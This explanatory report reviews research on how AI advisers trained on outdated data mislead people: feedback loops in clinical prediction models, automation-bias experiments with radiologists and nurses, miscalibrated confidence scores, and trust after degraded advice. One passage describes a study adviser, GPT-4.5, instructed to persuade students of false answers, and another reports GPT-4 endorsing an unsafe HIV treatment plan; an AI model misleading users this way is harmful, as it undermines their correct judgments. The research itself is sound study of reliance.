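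One of the researchers' comparisons is directly relevant to situational checks. They halved the number of errors entering the records, once by raising the model's cut-off and once by correcting errors at random. Random correction left the model in better condition. Raising the cut-off removes errors near the borderline but keeps the confident ones, while random correction removes some of both. So when a mechanic checks a job against the maker's sheet and logs 40, this helps more than one pump, because the entry is also a training example free of the adviser's error.

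Sometimes the evidence that the advice was wrong is never produced. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a hospital gets a definite diagnosis only for patients it tests. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves with a small example that retraining on such data can make a model as wrong as its settings allow. In loan terms, every applicant would repay, but the lender accepts only one in ten. The model has only one adjustable number, so retraining on the accepted applicants raises their predicted chance of repaying and lowers everyone else's, both as far as the settings allow. This happens even though the model has no influence on whether anyone repays.

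*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a loop can preserve a prediction based on old data. In its hypothetical example, a model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a transplant patient with severe lung failure. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient goes without it and dies. After being retrained on such cases, the model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save them, but the records can't show this because none of them receive it.

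A model can score well after deployment even though its use harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter predicted survival, so they lose the treatment, although their tumours respond to it better. They die sooner than before, which widens the survival gap between them and patients with slower-growing tumours. As a result, the model separates long from short survivors at least as well as it did before deployment.

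### When a good warning looks wrong

A useful warning can later look like a mistake. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis will soon have dangerously low blood pressure. Clinicians give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the blood pressure holds. The record now contains a high-risk patient who did not develop low blood pressure, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

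Retraining on such records can undo the benefit. Suppose a model warns about 100 patients who each have a 50% risk, and early treatment halves that risk, so 25 fall ill. A model retrained on these patients will put the risk at 25%. If the hospital's alarm goes off only above 30%, 100 similar patients next year get no warning and no early treatment, and 50 of them fall ill. Retraining on only that year's records puts the risk back at 50%, and the warnings resume. This corresponds to a negative $\beta$ in Hardt's equation, which makes the error change sign at every round.

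*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated a model that predicts death after admission to intensive care. It measured the model by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random patient who dies gets a higher score than a random patient who survives. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. When one correct warning in twenty prevented a death, a single retraining cut the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. With the alarm set to catch 90% of deaths, the share of survivors it flagged rose from 56% to 73%. The simulation also included a small number of patients harmed by neglect after a falsely reassuring prediction, so prevented deaths were not the only source of altered records.

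Data from a working system suggest a milder effect. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used CHARTwatch, a model that warns of deterioration on its medical wards, since 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert changed the outcome. They then tested retraining under a range of assumed rates. A rate of about one in ten fitted CHARTwatch best. Although this was twice the rate in Vaid's example, each retraining reduced AUC by less than 2%, with the losses adding up over successive rounds.

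The reason for the gap is unclear because the two studies used different patients and outcomes, and Colacci and colleagues presented theirs as a conference poster with little detail. The Toronto estimate deserves more weight for a hospital like St. Michael's because its main input came from real alerts, but neither study supports a general figure.

Using one model can also make hospital data less reliable for training others. Vaid and colleagues simulated a warning for acute kidney injury, which sometimes leads to death, and then used the same hospital records to train a separate model to predict deaths. In the simulation, preventing some kidney injuries also prevented some deaths, and even at the lowest prevention rate they tried, the new model's specificity was 0.58 instead of 0.63. The team that builds the second model may not know that the first was in use.

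A fall in accuracy after deployment may therefore mean that the data are out of date or that the warnings work. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, in a simplified case, that if a model's probabilities match the outcomes both before and after doctors start using it, the model has changed nothing and was not useful for treatment decisions. To tell whether accuracy fell because of outdated data or effective warnings, a hospital needs to know which patients doctors treated because of a warning.

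### When old data do no harm

Many facts do not go out of date. Ten-year-old work orders are still good evidence about the steel housings, because neither the metal nor the thread has changed. Some predictions are also safe from both feedback loops. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of weather forecasts, which do not affect whether it rains.

Populations may change slowly enough for a model to last. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every clinical model has an expiry date, usually implicit, but that date may be some way off. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which hospital mortality models remained effective for more than a year after training. A gradual decline gives a hospital time to respond, whereas a new housing or a withdrawn drug makes the old answer wrong at once.

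An error may also leave the operator's action unchanged. If a doctor treats patients whose risk is above 20%, it makes no difference whether an outdated model puts a patient's risk at 4% or 6%. Only 32% of the bearing alarm's alerts are now right, but if opening a pump costs 500 dollars and a failed bearing costs 20,000, the expected loss from ignoring an alert is still about 6,400 dollars, so the operator should keep opening pumps. Ordering a new bearing because of the alert alone would be a mistake, though it might have seemed reasonable when most alerts were right.

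## Experiments in which people receive wrong AI advice

The calculations so far assume that operators who skip the check act on whatever error the adviser makes. Researchers test this by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it. The participants in the experiments below were mostly doctors, nurses, students and paid online volunteers, so applying the results to mechanics, pilots or intelligence analysts requires some extrapolation.

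### Doctors and nurses who follow wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed a new AI product had made the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, which gave the system some credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and for 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

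The 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists overstates the harm from wrong AI suggestions because it also includes the benefit of right ones. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, notes that the study did not compare these results with readings done without AI. If an inexperienced radiologist would have got 65% right alone, right suggestions added about 15 points and wrong ones took away about 45.

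Two smaller studies also tested people without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with the false marks. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the stable result among the most experienced readers could be due to chance.

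The other study examined what happens when the AI misses a cancer. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI marks while a device tracked their eyes. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, adds that readers looked at these cases less often and for less time. Many of them may therefore never have seen the cancer, rather than seeing it and deferring to the AI.

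This is the omission error that Skitka found in her simulated flight task. She and her colleagues argue that it happens because people with automated cues put less effort into seeking other information or processing all the information they have (quoted in Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023, *Black Box Warning*).

Doctors also follow wrong advice when they think it comes from a person. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine each read eight chest X-rays, six with correct advice and two with wrong advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors it came from an AI system and others it came from an experienced radiologist. Both the radiologists and the other doctors made far more accurate diagnoses with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the stated source made no significant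 difference.

Gaube and colleagues call a doctor "susceptible" if the doctor misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice. By this measure, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors were susceptible. The measure is rough because some of them would have missed both cases without any advice. A doctor who gets 60% of such cases right alone would miss two in a row 16% of the time. Still, the result suggests that much of what looks like automation bias is ordinary deference to advice. But doctors usually form a first impression before asking a colleague, whereas an AI system may present its answer before they have one.

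People can defer to a language model even when they have been trained in AI and are free to choose whether to use it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group could consult the model's unaltered suggestions, while the other could consult suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors for three of six cases. Sánchez reports that the second group reasoned less accurately. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, only that it didn't fully protect these physicians. The registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), names ChatGPT-4o as the model. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the researchers wrote the mistakes in this trial themselves, so the model's age matters little here.

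*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), a pilot study, recruited 59 registered nurses and nine physicians through an online panel that relied on participants to state their own profession. Each participant read 21 short descriptions of invented patients and accepted or rejected an AI recommendation for each. Ten recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. After each decision, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right, and won or lost ten points.

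Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16%). They made the correct decision 66% of the time, compared with 48% for someone who accepted every recommendation, so they could tell right from wrong advice to some extent. The rejections include 50 cases in which a participant did not answer within the time limit. Without these cases, participants accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of the right ones.

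In the pilot, Choudhury and colleagues gave GPT-4 a medical textbook from 2010 as reference material for writing the patient descriptions and diagnoses, then checked the diagnoses against the same book. The only check that did not depend on the book was a review by a physician, who read everything and found nothing to correct in the diagnoses. The cases concerned common conditions, so the book's age may have done no harm. But if treatment had changed for any of them, a nurse who rejected the outdated recommendation might have been counted as under-relying on the AI.

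### Doubting advice and following it anyway

Participants in several of these experiments seem to have had doubts about the advice they followed. In the nurses' pilot, participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale than their trust in right ones, before learning which were wrong. Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists thought less of advice when they believed it came from an AI, but followed it as often as advice they believed came from a colleague. Doctors were also less confident when their diagnosis was wrong.

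These are averages, as Choudhury and colleagues point out, so they don't prove that any particular nurse saw an error and accepted it anyway. One nurse might have distrusted and rejected a recommendation that another trusted and accepted. But the results show that a hospital can't infer from low trust scores that its staff will reject bad advice.

Limited evidence suggests that seeing a language model's written reasoning does not help people reject advice they doubt. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed patients with rare blood diseases, then saw a model's answer and tried again. When the answer was misleading, they tended to rate it as neutral or poor, but their second answers mostly stayed the same or got worse. The odds ratio for this effect was 46, with a confidence interval from 6 to more than 5,000, so its size is very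 uncertain. Seeing the model's reasoning on a third attempt did not help. An unchanged answer does not necessarily show over-reliance, since the physician may have ignored the model.

### Why some people resist

Some groups defer less to AI advice. In a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues, which Choudhury and colleagues compare with their own, 223 dermatologists classified skin images with AI advice. They relied little on the AI and mostly trusted their own judgment, but they relied more on the advice when it was right than when it was wrong.

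*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided level. The matching number of participants suggests that this is the same experiment. If so, the dermatologists relied little on the AI on average but were still less accurate with wrong advice than with none.

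One obvious explanation for the difference is that the dermatologists were specialists working in their own field, while most participants in the nurses' pilot do not usually make diagnoses. Comparisons within single experiments support this explanation.

| Study | Measure | Less expert | More expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Right category despite a wrong suggestion | 19.8% | 45.5% |
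| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* | Fall in "unremarkable" ratings after a false mark | 40 points | 0 points |
| Gaube and colleagues | Wrong diagnosis in both cases with wrong advice | 42% | 28% |

Expertise helped in all three experiments, but even very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category more often than not when the suggestion was wrong. The kind of expertise may matter more than its length. Within each group of doctors, none of the personal characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured, including years of experience, significantly predicted who was susceptible.

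Schwartz and colleagues, a team that includes infectious-disease specialists, asked GPT-3.5 for a plan to treat a patient with HIV and a fungal infection of the brain's lining. It recommended starting HIV drugs within two weeks, although a randomised trial had found that such early treatment increases deaths. GPT-4 approved the plan when asked to review it, and acknowledged the problem only after the team named the trial. Someone who did not know about the trial would have had no reason to bring it up, and would have seen two models agree on the plan. Both models are now several generations old, but a similar difficulty would arise with any fluent answer.

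Expertise of this kind protects an operator only when the operator's knowledge is more current than the system's. A mechanic with twenty years on the steel pumps remembers 60 newton-metres as the right torque, and an outdated system confirms it. A new colleague who reads the sheet in the box might do better. In the experiments above, researchers devised or selected wrong answers for experts to catch. Experts may find it harder to catch an answer that used to be right, but these studies don't establish that.

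The task itself explains less, since dermatologists looking at skin and radiologists looking at mammograms both classify images, yet the dermatologists relied little on the advice while the radiologists often followed it. The form of the advice may matter more. Sánchez suggests that a mark on a scan is easy to verify because the doctor can look at the marked spot, while checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In the checking rule, a mark has a lower $c$. A suggested BI-RADS category is a conclusion even though it concerns an image, which would help explain why Dratsch's radiologists deferred to it.

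This explanation fits the differences between cases in Gaube and colleagues' experiment. Wrong advice did relatively little damage on one of the easier X-rays and much more on two where the disease lay behind the heart or at the top of a lung, places where doctors often miss things. A doctor who did not know to look there could not easily tell that the advice was wrong. But the explanation remains a hypothesis, because none of these studies varied how hard the advice was to verify while keeping the advice and the participants the same. It also doesn't explain why a false mark on a brain scan, which ought to be easy to verify too, still swayed inexperienced readers.

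People can also make mistakes by rejecting good AI advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some physicians may have dismissed right answers that contradicted their first impression, or asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not test why physicians using the model scored lower than the model alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial with GPT-4 found a modest improvement. A hospital that taught its doctors to distrust all AI advice would reduce over-reliance but lose this kind of benefit.

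### How the experimenter's error rate shapes the result

Researchers supply far more wrong advice than a working system would so that they can measure its effect. It made up 25% of cases in Gaube's experiment, 30% in the main part of Dratsch's, half in one arm of the language-model trial and 52% in the nurses' pilot. These experiments can show what happens when advice is wrong, but not whether people are better off with the system overall.

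A little algebra separates the two. Let $g$ be the average gain in accuracy when the advice is right, $h$ the average loss when it is wrong, and $p$ the share of advice that is wrong. The advice helps on balance when

$$g(1-p) > hp, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \frac{g}{g+h}$$

If cases with right and wrong suggestions were equally hard, $g + h$ is the gap between accuracy with right and with wrong suggestions, which in Dratsch's experiment was about 60 points for inexperienced radiologists and 37 for very experienced ones. If right suggestions add 10 points for both groups, inexperienced radiologists do better with the system than alone as long as fewer than 17% of its suggestions are wrong, and very experienced ones as long as fewer than 27% are. Both groups would therefore do worse with the system at the experiment's 30% error rate, but better at 2%.

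This matters for outdated data because $p$ rises as the data age. Inexperienced people would reach the point where the advice begins to harm them well before experts did, and they would be the least likely to notice.

Results from actual screening are more reassuring than the laboratory figures. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to mammography with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Readers with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard arm. If they had been overlooking many of the cancers that the AI missed, more cancers should have surfaced between screening rounds, but the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. The fall from 71% to 39% in the eye-tracking study may still occur when the AI misses a cancer, but a good system misses few enough for the gains to outweigh it. MASAI tested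 one AI system in one national programme, and it doesn't show what would happen after that system's data had aged.

People do not always check a computer's advice, even when mistakes have real consequences. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. Inexperienced radiologists given wrong suggestions misclassified a much larger share of mammograms, 80%, but the tasks and the people differ too much for this comparison to show how much having a real patient matters.

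Laboratory conditions could make people accept wrong advice more or less often than they would at work. A participant in a web experiment loses almost nothing by being wrong, so $L$ in the checking rule is close to zero and a rational participant might not bother to check. But someone who keeps seeing wrong advice should become more suspicious than a clinician whose system has been right all month. The nurses in Choudhury's pilot learned the result of every decision within moments, which few nurses do at work, and still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. These experiments therefore give much stronger evidence that wrong advice misleads people than of how many it misleads, and their acceptance rates should not be applied to a hospital ward or a plant.

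### Misreading how likely the advice is to be right

People can also make mistakes because they misunderstand a probability. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives a standard example from breast screening. The test detects 80% of cancers, but the disease is so rare that only about 7% of the women it flags have it. Physicians asked how likely a flagged woman is to have cancer often answer 80%. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect because the physicians overlook how rare the disease is.

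von Felten and colleagues tested how this tendency combines with a system whose training data have the wrong base rates. They asked 46 British volunteers to decide from ten symptoms whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions described colds as the most common of the three and dengue as very rare in Europe. Each volunteer used two AI tools. The researchers had trained one on equal numbers of patients with each disease and the other on data in which about nine patients in ten had dengue. A tool trained during a dengue outbreak and still in use afterwards would have a similar fault, which is a case of prior shift.

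For each patient, the volunteers made a diagnosis, saw the tool's advice, and could then change their diagnosis. With the balanced tool, the odds that they chose dengue over a cold fell by about a fifth after they saw the advice. With the dengue-heavy tool, the odds rose by more than half. Over the course of the trials, volunteers using the dengue-heavy tool also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing any advice, as if they had begun to assume the disease was as common as the tool's advice implied.

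Yet the same volunteers often distrusted the dengue-heavy tool. When their first diagnosis was wrong and the tool was right, they switched to its answer only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced tool. Overall accuracy can't explain the difference, because the researchers chose the cases so that each tool was right exactly half the time. People seem to have noticed that the tool kept suggesting dengue, and discounted its advice even when it was right. A system with outdated base rates may therefore lead the same person to rely on it too much in some cases and too little in others.

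The finding on base-rate neglect is less secure. Although the instructions called dengue very rare, even the balanced set contained the three diseases in equal proportions. A volunteer who believed the instructions would almost never have chosen dengue and would have missed many of the dengue patients in the experiment. Volunteers who chose it more often over time may have been learning the mix of patients they were being shown. Von Felten and colleagues also added the analysis of changes over time after registering their plan, so that finding needs to be replicated.

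Many systems show a confidence score beside each answer, and this score can mislead people even when they read it correctly. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs. Participants guessed first, then saw the AI's answer with a percentage, then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its stated confidence averaged 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third, so only the 70% group saw well-calibrated scores.

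| Average stated confidence | Actual accuracy | AI answers adopted | Gain in participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 70% | 7.2 points |

When the stated confidence was ten points too high or too low, people lost about 40% of the benefit they could have had from the AI. Those who saw inflated scores adopted more wrong answers, and those who saw deflated scores rejected more right ones. When asked whether the AI's confidence was too low, about right or too high, only 26% of the inflated-score group and 29% of the deflated-score group answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. Telling people about the miscalibration helped them notice it but led them to reject more good advice, so their results did not improve significantly.

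Outdated data can produce the same condition without anyone misreporting anything. If a model was right 80% of the time when its developers set its confidence scores, but is now right only 70% of the time because the world has changed, it will still display 80%. Its users are in the position of Li's third group, but their task is even harder because the score was accurate when they learned to rely on it.

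The study used a low-stakes guessing game and assigned every participant a fixed level of miscalibration. Doctors who follow the same patients for weeks might notice a false score sooner if they find out how the patients fare.

### Errors that outlast the system

People who have used a faulty AI system may keep making its errors after it is corrected. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with a made-up disease. Participants judged whether patients were ill by deciding whether dark or light cells were more common in simulated tissue samples, each a grid of 2,500 cells. Some participants also saw an AI's label above each sample. The label was right for 50 of 60 samples but always wrong for one kind, in which the colours were split 40 to 60.

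The task was easy to check, since the evidence was on the same screen as the advice. In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those with AI misjudged an average of 2.21 of the ten critical samples, compared with 0.69 for those without AI. Both groups made almost no errors on the other samples. Most people with AI still judged most of the critical samples correctly, so easy checking seems to help, but the wrong labels still roughly tripled the number of errors.

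In the second experiment, with 199 online volunteers, Vicente and Matute took the AI away after 60 samples. Participants misjudged 35% of the critical samples with the AI and 18% after it was removed. A group that never had AI misjudged about 5% in both parts. The participants who had used AI also leaned in the direction of its error on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. Of these participants, 58% said they had noticed mistakes in the advice.

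In a third experiment, practising without AI first did not protect people from its mistakes. Participants who began without AI misjudged 7% of the critical samples, then 37% once the AI labels appeared. Those who began with AI misjudged 37%, then 33% after the screen showed that the AI was off. Across the two groups, 81% of participants had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People who had been reading the labels may have needed time to start looking carefully at the samples again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI's answers. Errors stayed concentrated on the kind of sample the AI had got wrong, but this was also the hardest kind with a right answer, so slow readjustment could explain some of this pattern. The evenly split samples give better evidence for a learned rule, because people's guesses on them leaned towards the AI's error,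 and inattention alone would not cause that.

The paper describes the influence as long-term, but participants completed the unaided part directly after the aided part, in the same session. The experiments did not test whether the effect would last until the next day. The participants also had no experience of the task and no real patients whose outcomes could have revealed their mistakes.

Sánchez describes a longer study, by Budzyń and colleagues, of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI that marks possible growths during colonoscopy. The researchers compared only procedures done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The procedures were not randomly assigned, so differences in patients or season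 may explain some of the fall. If the AI caused it, the doctors had probably become less watchful in general, whereas Vicente and Matute's participants had picked up a particular mistake.

At the plant with the outdated adviser, a learned mistake could persist after the adviser is corrected. If the contractor updates the manual page, the thresholds and the training data, the adviser will begin to recommend 40 for aluminium pumps. But a mechanic who has set the wrench to 60 for a year may no longer ask about housing bolts. That mechanic would keep tightening them to 60 from memory and logging it, and the adviser would next be retrained on those logs.

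## Experiments in which AI advice gets worse during use

In most of the experiments above, the share of wrong advice stayed the same throughout the main task. To imitate ageing data, researchers let participants get used to a reliable system, then make its advice worse without telling them and record whether they notice and adapt.

### A sudden drop in a chess task

The clearest example is a chess study, *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The published data, *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (2022), cover 100 people who each solved 30 puzzles. For every puzzle, participants chose a move alone, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final move and learned how good that move was. In one group, 80% of the AI's suggestions were good through puzzle 20, and 20% were good after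 that. The other group had the poor AI first and the good one later.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed this study and four others, with 1,074 participants in total, to measure how much of their performance people keep when AI advice goes wrong. In the group whose AI got worse, participants made an advantageous final move on 69.6% of puzzles 11 to 20. The figure fell to 20.8% on the next five puzzles, then rose to 32.8% on the last five.

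Liu divides performance in each block of puzzles after the drop by performance before it. If $p_k$ is this ratio for block $k$, and no block beats the baseline, the two main measures are

$$D = 1 - \min_k p_k, \qquad FR = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(1 - p_k)$$

$D$ is the largest loss of performance, and functional resilience, $FR$, is the average share that remains over the $K$ blocks. A brief dip and a long collapse can have the same $D$, but the long collapse has a lower $FR$. In the chess data the two ratios are 0.30 and 0.47, so $D$ is 0.70 and $FR$ is about 0.385. With all of the first 20 puzzles as the baseline, $FR$ is 0.443.

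Scores recovered slightly, rising 12 points between the last two blocks, with a confidence interval of 5 to 19 points that excludes zero. Of the 48 people whose earlier scores were high enough for Liu to calculate a meaningful ratio, only four (8%) returned to 90% of their own baseline. Five puzzles are too few to judge any one person's recovery well, and some people might have adapted further with more than ten.

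Liu used the moves that people chose before seeing the AI's suggestion as a placebo check. If the last ten puzzles had been harder, or the players had grown tired, these unaided moves should have got worse too. They showed no clear sign of this, since the change after puzzle 20 was similar in both groups ($p = 0.67$). But the odds of a good final move fell by a factor of about ten in the group whose AI got worse, relative to the group whose AI improved, though part of that gap comes from the second group's gains.

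The check shows that the damage came after the AI's suggestion, but it doesn't show that bad advice left people worse off than no advice. The baseline of 69.6% already included help from a good AI. If these players would have found a good move 20% of the time alone, a score of 20.8% means that they lost only the benefit of that help. If they would have managed 40% alone, the bad advice roughly halved their performance. Someone who accepted every suggestion from the poor AI would also score near 20%, so we can't tell from the average alone whether the players were weak or trusted the AI.

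The chess study is also the only one of the five in which the AI's quality changed over time. The other four mixed occasional wrong advice with right advice, and Liu used them mainly to test the measures. In an art task, wrong advice cut correct answers from 51% to 34%, and among the 223 dermatologists from the previous section it cut them from 51% to 44%. People in the art task whose accuracy suffered least from wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right, so a person can look resilient just by ignoring the AI. In a trip-planning task, final accuracy on cases with wrong advice ranged from 21% to 72% between conditions, but most of that variation existed before participants saw the advice. Recording only final answers might have made the AI appear responsible for it.

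### Knowing one's own ability

Liu tested whether people cope better with bad AI advice when they judge their own ability more accurately. In a logical-reasoning study of 249 online volunteers, some took a tutorial between two batches of tasks. Among those who had misjudged their performance, the tutorial cut the average error in self-assessment by about a third, from 1.67 to 1.14. It did not clearly change how often people ended up with the right answer when the AI was wrong. The estimated effect was −1.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval of −8.9 to +6.0.

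The tutorial may therefore have had a benefit too small for the study to detect. But someone can know that they get six in ten questions right without knowing which of the AI's answers are wrong.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites the chess study as evidence that people's confidence in themselves may contribute more to their reliance on AI than their confidence in the AI does. If so, a player who follows a bad suggestion and blames their own play might keep relying on the AI after its advice has got worse.

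### How much depends on feedback

The chess players learned the result of every move immediately, whereas many operators learn the results of their decisions months later or never. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much feedback matters by giving it to some people and not others.

In the third experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 reasoning questions and then received advice on five of them from the language model GPT-4.5. The adviser was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all four. The fifth was a question the student had already answered correctly with high confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always gave a wrong answer to it. Some students could discuss each question with the adviser, while others saw only a one-line hint stating its answer.

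| Students who switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question | Adviser right on the first four | Adviser wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students learned to discount an adviser that kept making mistakes. Without it, the adviser's record made no reliable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The record also made no reliable difference in an earlier experiment without feedback. On questions students were unsure about, about nine in ten accepted the adviser's final answer whether it had been right four times or wrong four times. They did rate the consistently wrong adviser as wrong more often than the consistently right one, but, as in the nurses' pilot, some awareness of error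 did not lead them to reject the advice.

The left-hand column is closest to the case of a system whose data have just gone out of date. These students had learned from feedback that the adviser was reliable, and two-thirds then gave up a correct answer after talking to it, compared with 38% of those who had received no feedback. This suggests that feedback on good answers can make the first bad ones more dangerous, even if feedback on bad answers later protects people. Jones and colleagues did not plan this comparison, however, so it needs to be tested separately.

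This adviser was instructed to persuade people of a falsehood, unlike an adviser with an outdated manual. An answer such as "60 newton-metres" is more like the bare hint, which misled fewer students. But those students were almost certain of their own answers, whereas a mechanic usually asks because they don't know the torque. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students were unsure about the last question, and 96% of the 24 students accepted a false answer to it after four correct ones.

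### Drops that people barely register

In a more realistic setting, users responded little when the advice got worse. For *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that recorded estimates of the user's trust and the machine's reliability. Fifteen people used it for tasks in hiring, finance or law, five in each field, and the system logged 144 steps. A hidden observer planted faults in some of the answers and lowered the reliability estimate by hand. The trust estimate was based on whether participants accepted each answer and how they rated it.

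After 16 of 25 such degradations, the trust estimate didn't change. Ding and colleagues measured the response one step later, after participants had seen and rated the faulty answer, so timing alone doesn't explain the result. When trust did change, it had no consistent direction. On average, it fell among hiring experts and rose among financial novices. The screen showed participants both estimates throughout, including the drops in the machine's score.

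Some participants did react. In one legal session, the participant's trust estimate fell from 0.88 to 0.65 after the reliability estimate dropped from 0.73 to 0.49. Those who didn't react may have missed the fault or seen it and thought it unimportant for the task, and the log doesn't show which. The size of each fault was also the observer's judgment. Ding and colleagues say their results describe the prototype and not its users, which is the right reading with 15 participants.

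### When trust falls and stays down

People can also react too strongly and for too long. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a betting game with 297 online participants. Each person saw 60 made-up questions, each with an AI's answer and its stated confidence. For each question, they decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and then learned the result. Normally the AI was right about 70% of the time and showed higher confidence when it was right. In the main test, it gave ten normal answers, then five wrong ones with confidence of 70% or more, then 45 normal ones.

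Bets in this group averaged 5 cents, compared with 7 in a group that saw only normal answers, and they stayed lower to the end. Participants earned about 4.0 cents per question after the confident errors, compared with 5.2 in the other group. Five correct answers given with very low confidence reduced bets less than five confident errors did.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors, with about 30 people in most groups.

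| Confident errors in a row | Average bet after question 40 | Correct decisions after question 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% |

A single error had no statistically significant effect on bets. After a run of five errors, participants eventually judged the AI's answers almost as well as those who had seen no such run, but they still bet 1.5 cents less. Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bet as a measure of trust in the AI. Since participants bet on their own judgment of each answer, a low bet could also mean that they doubted their ability to interpret the AI's confidence scores.

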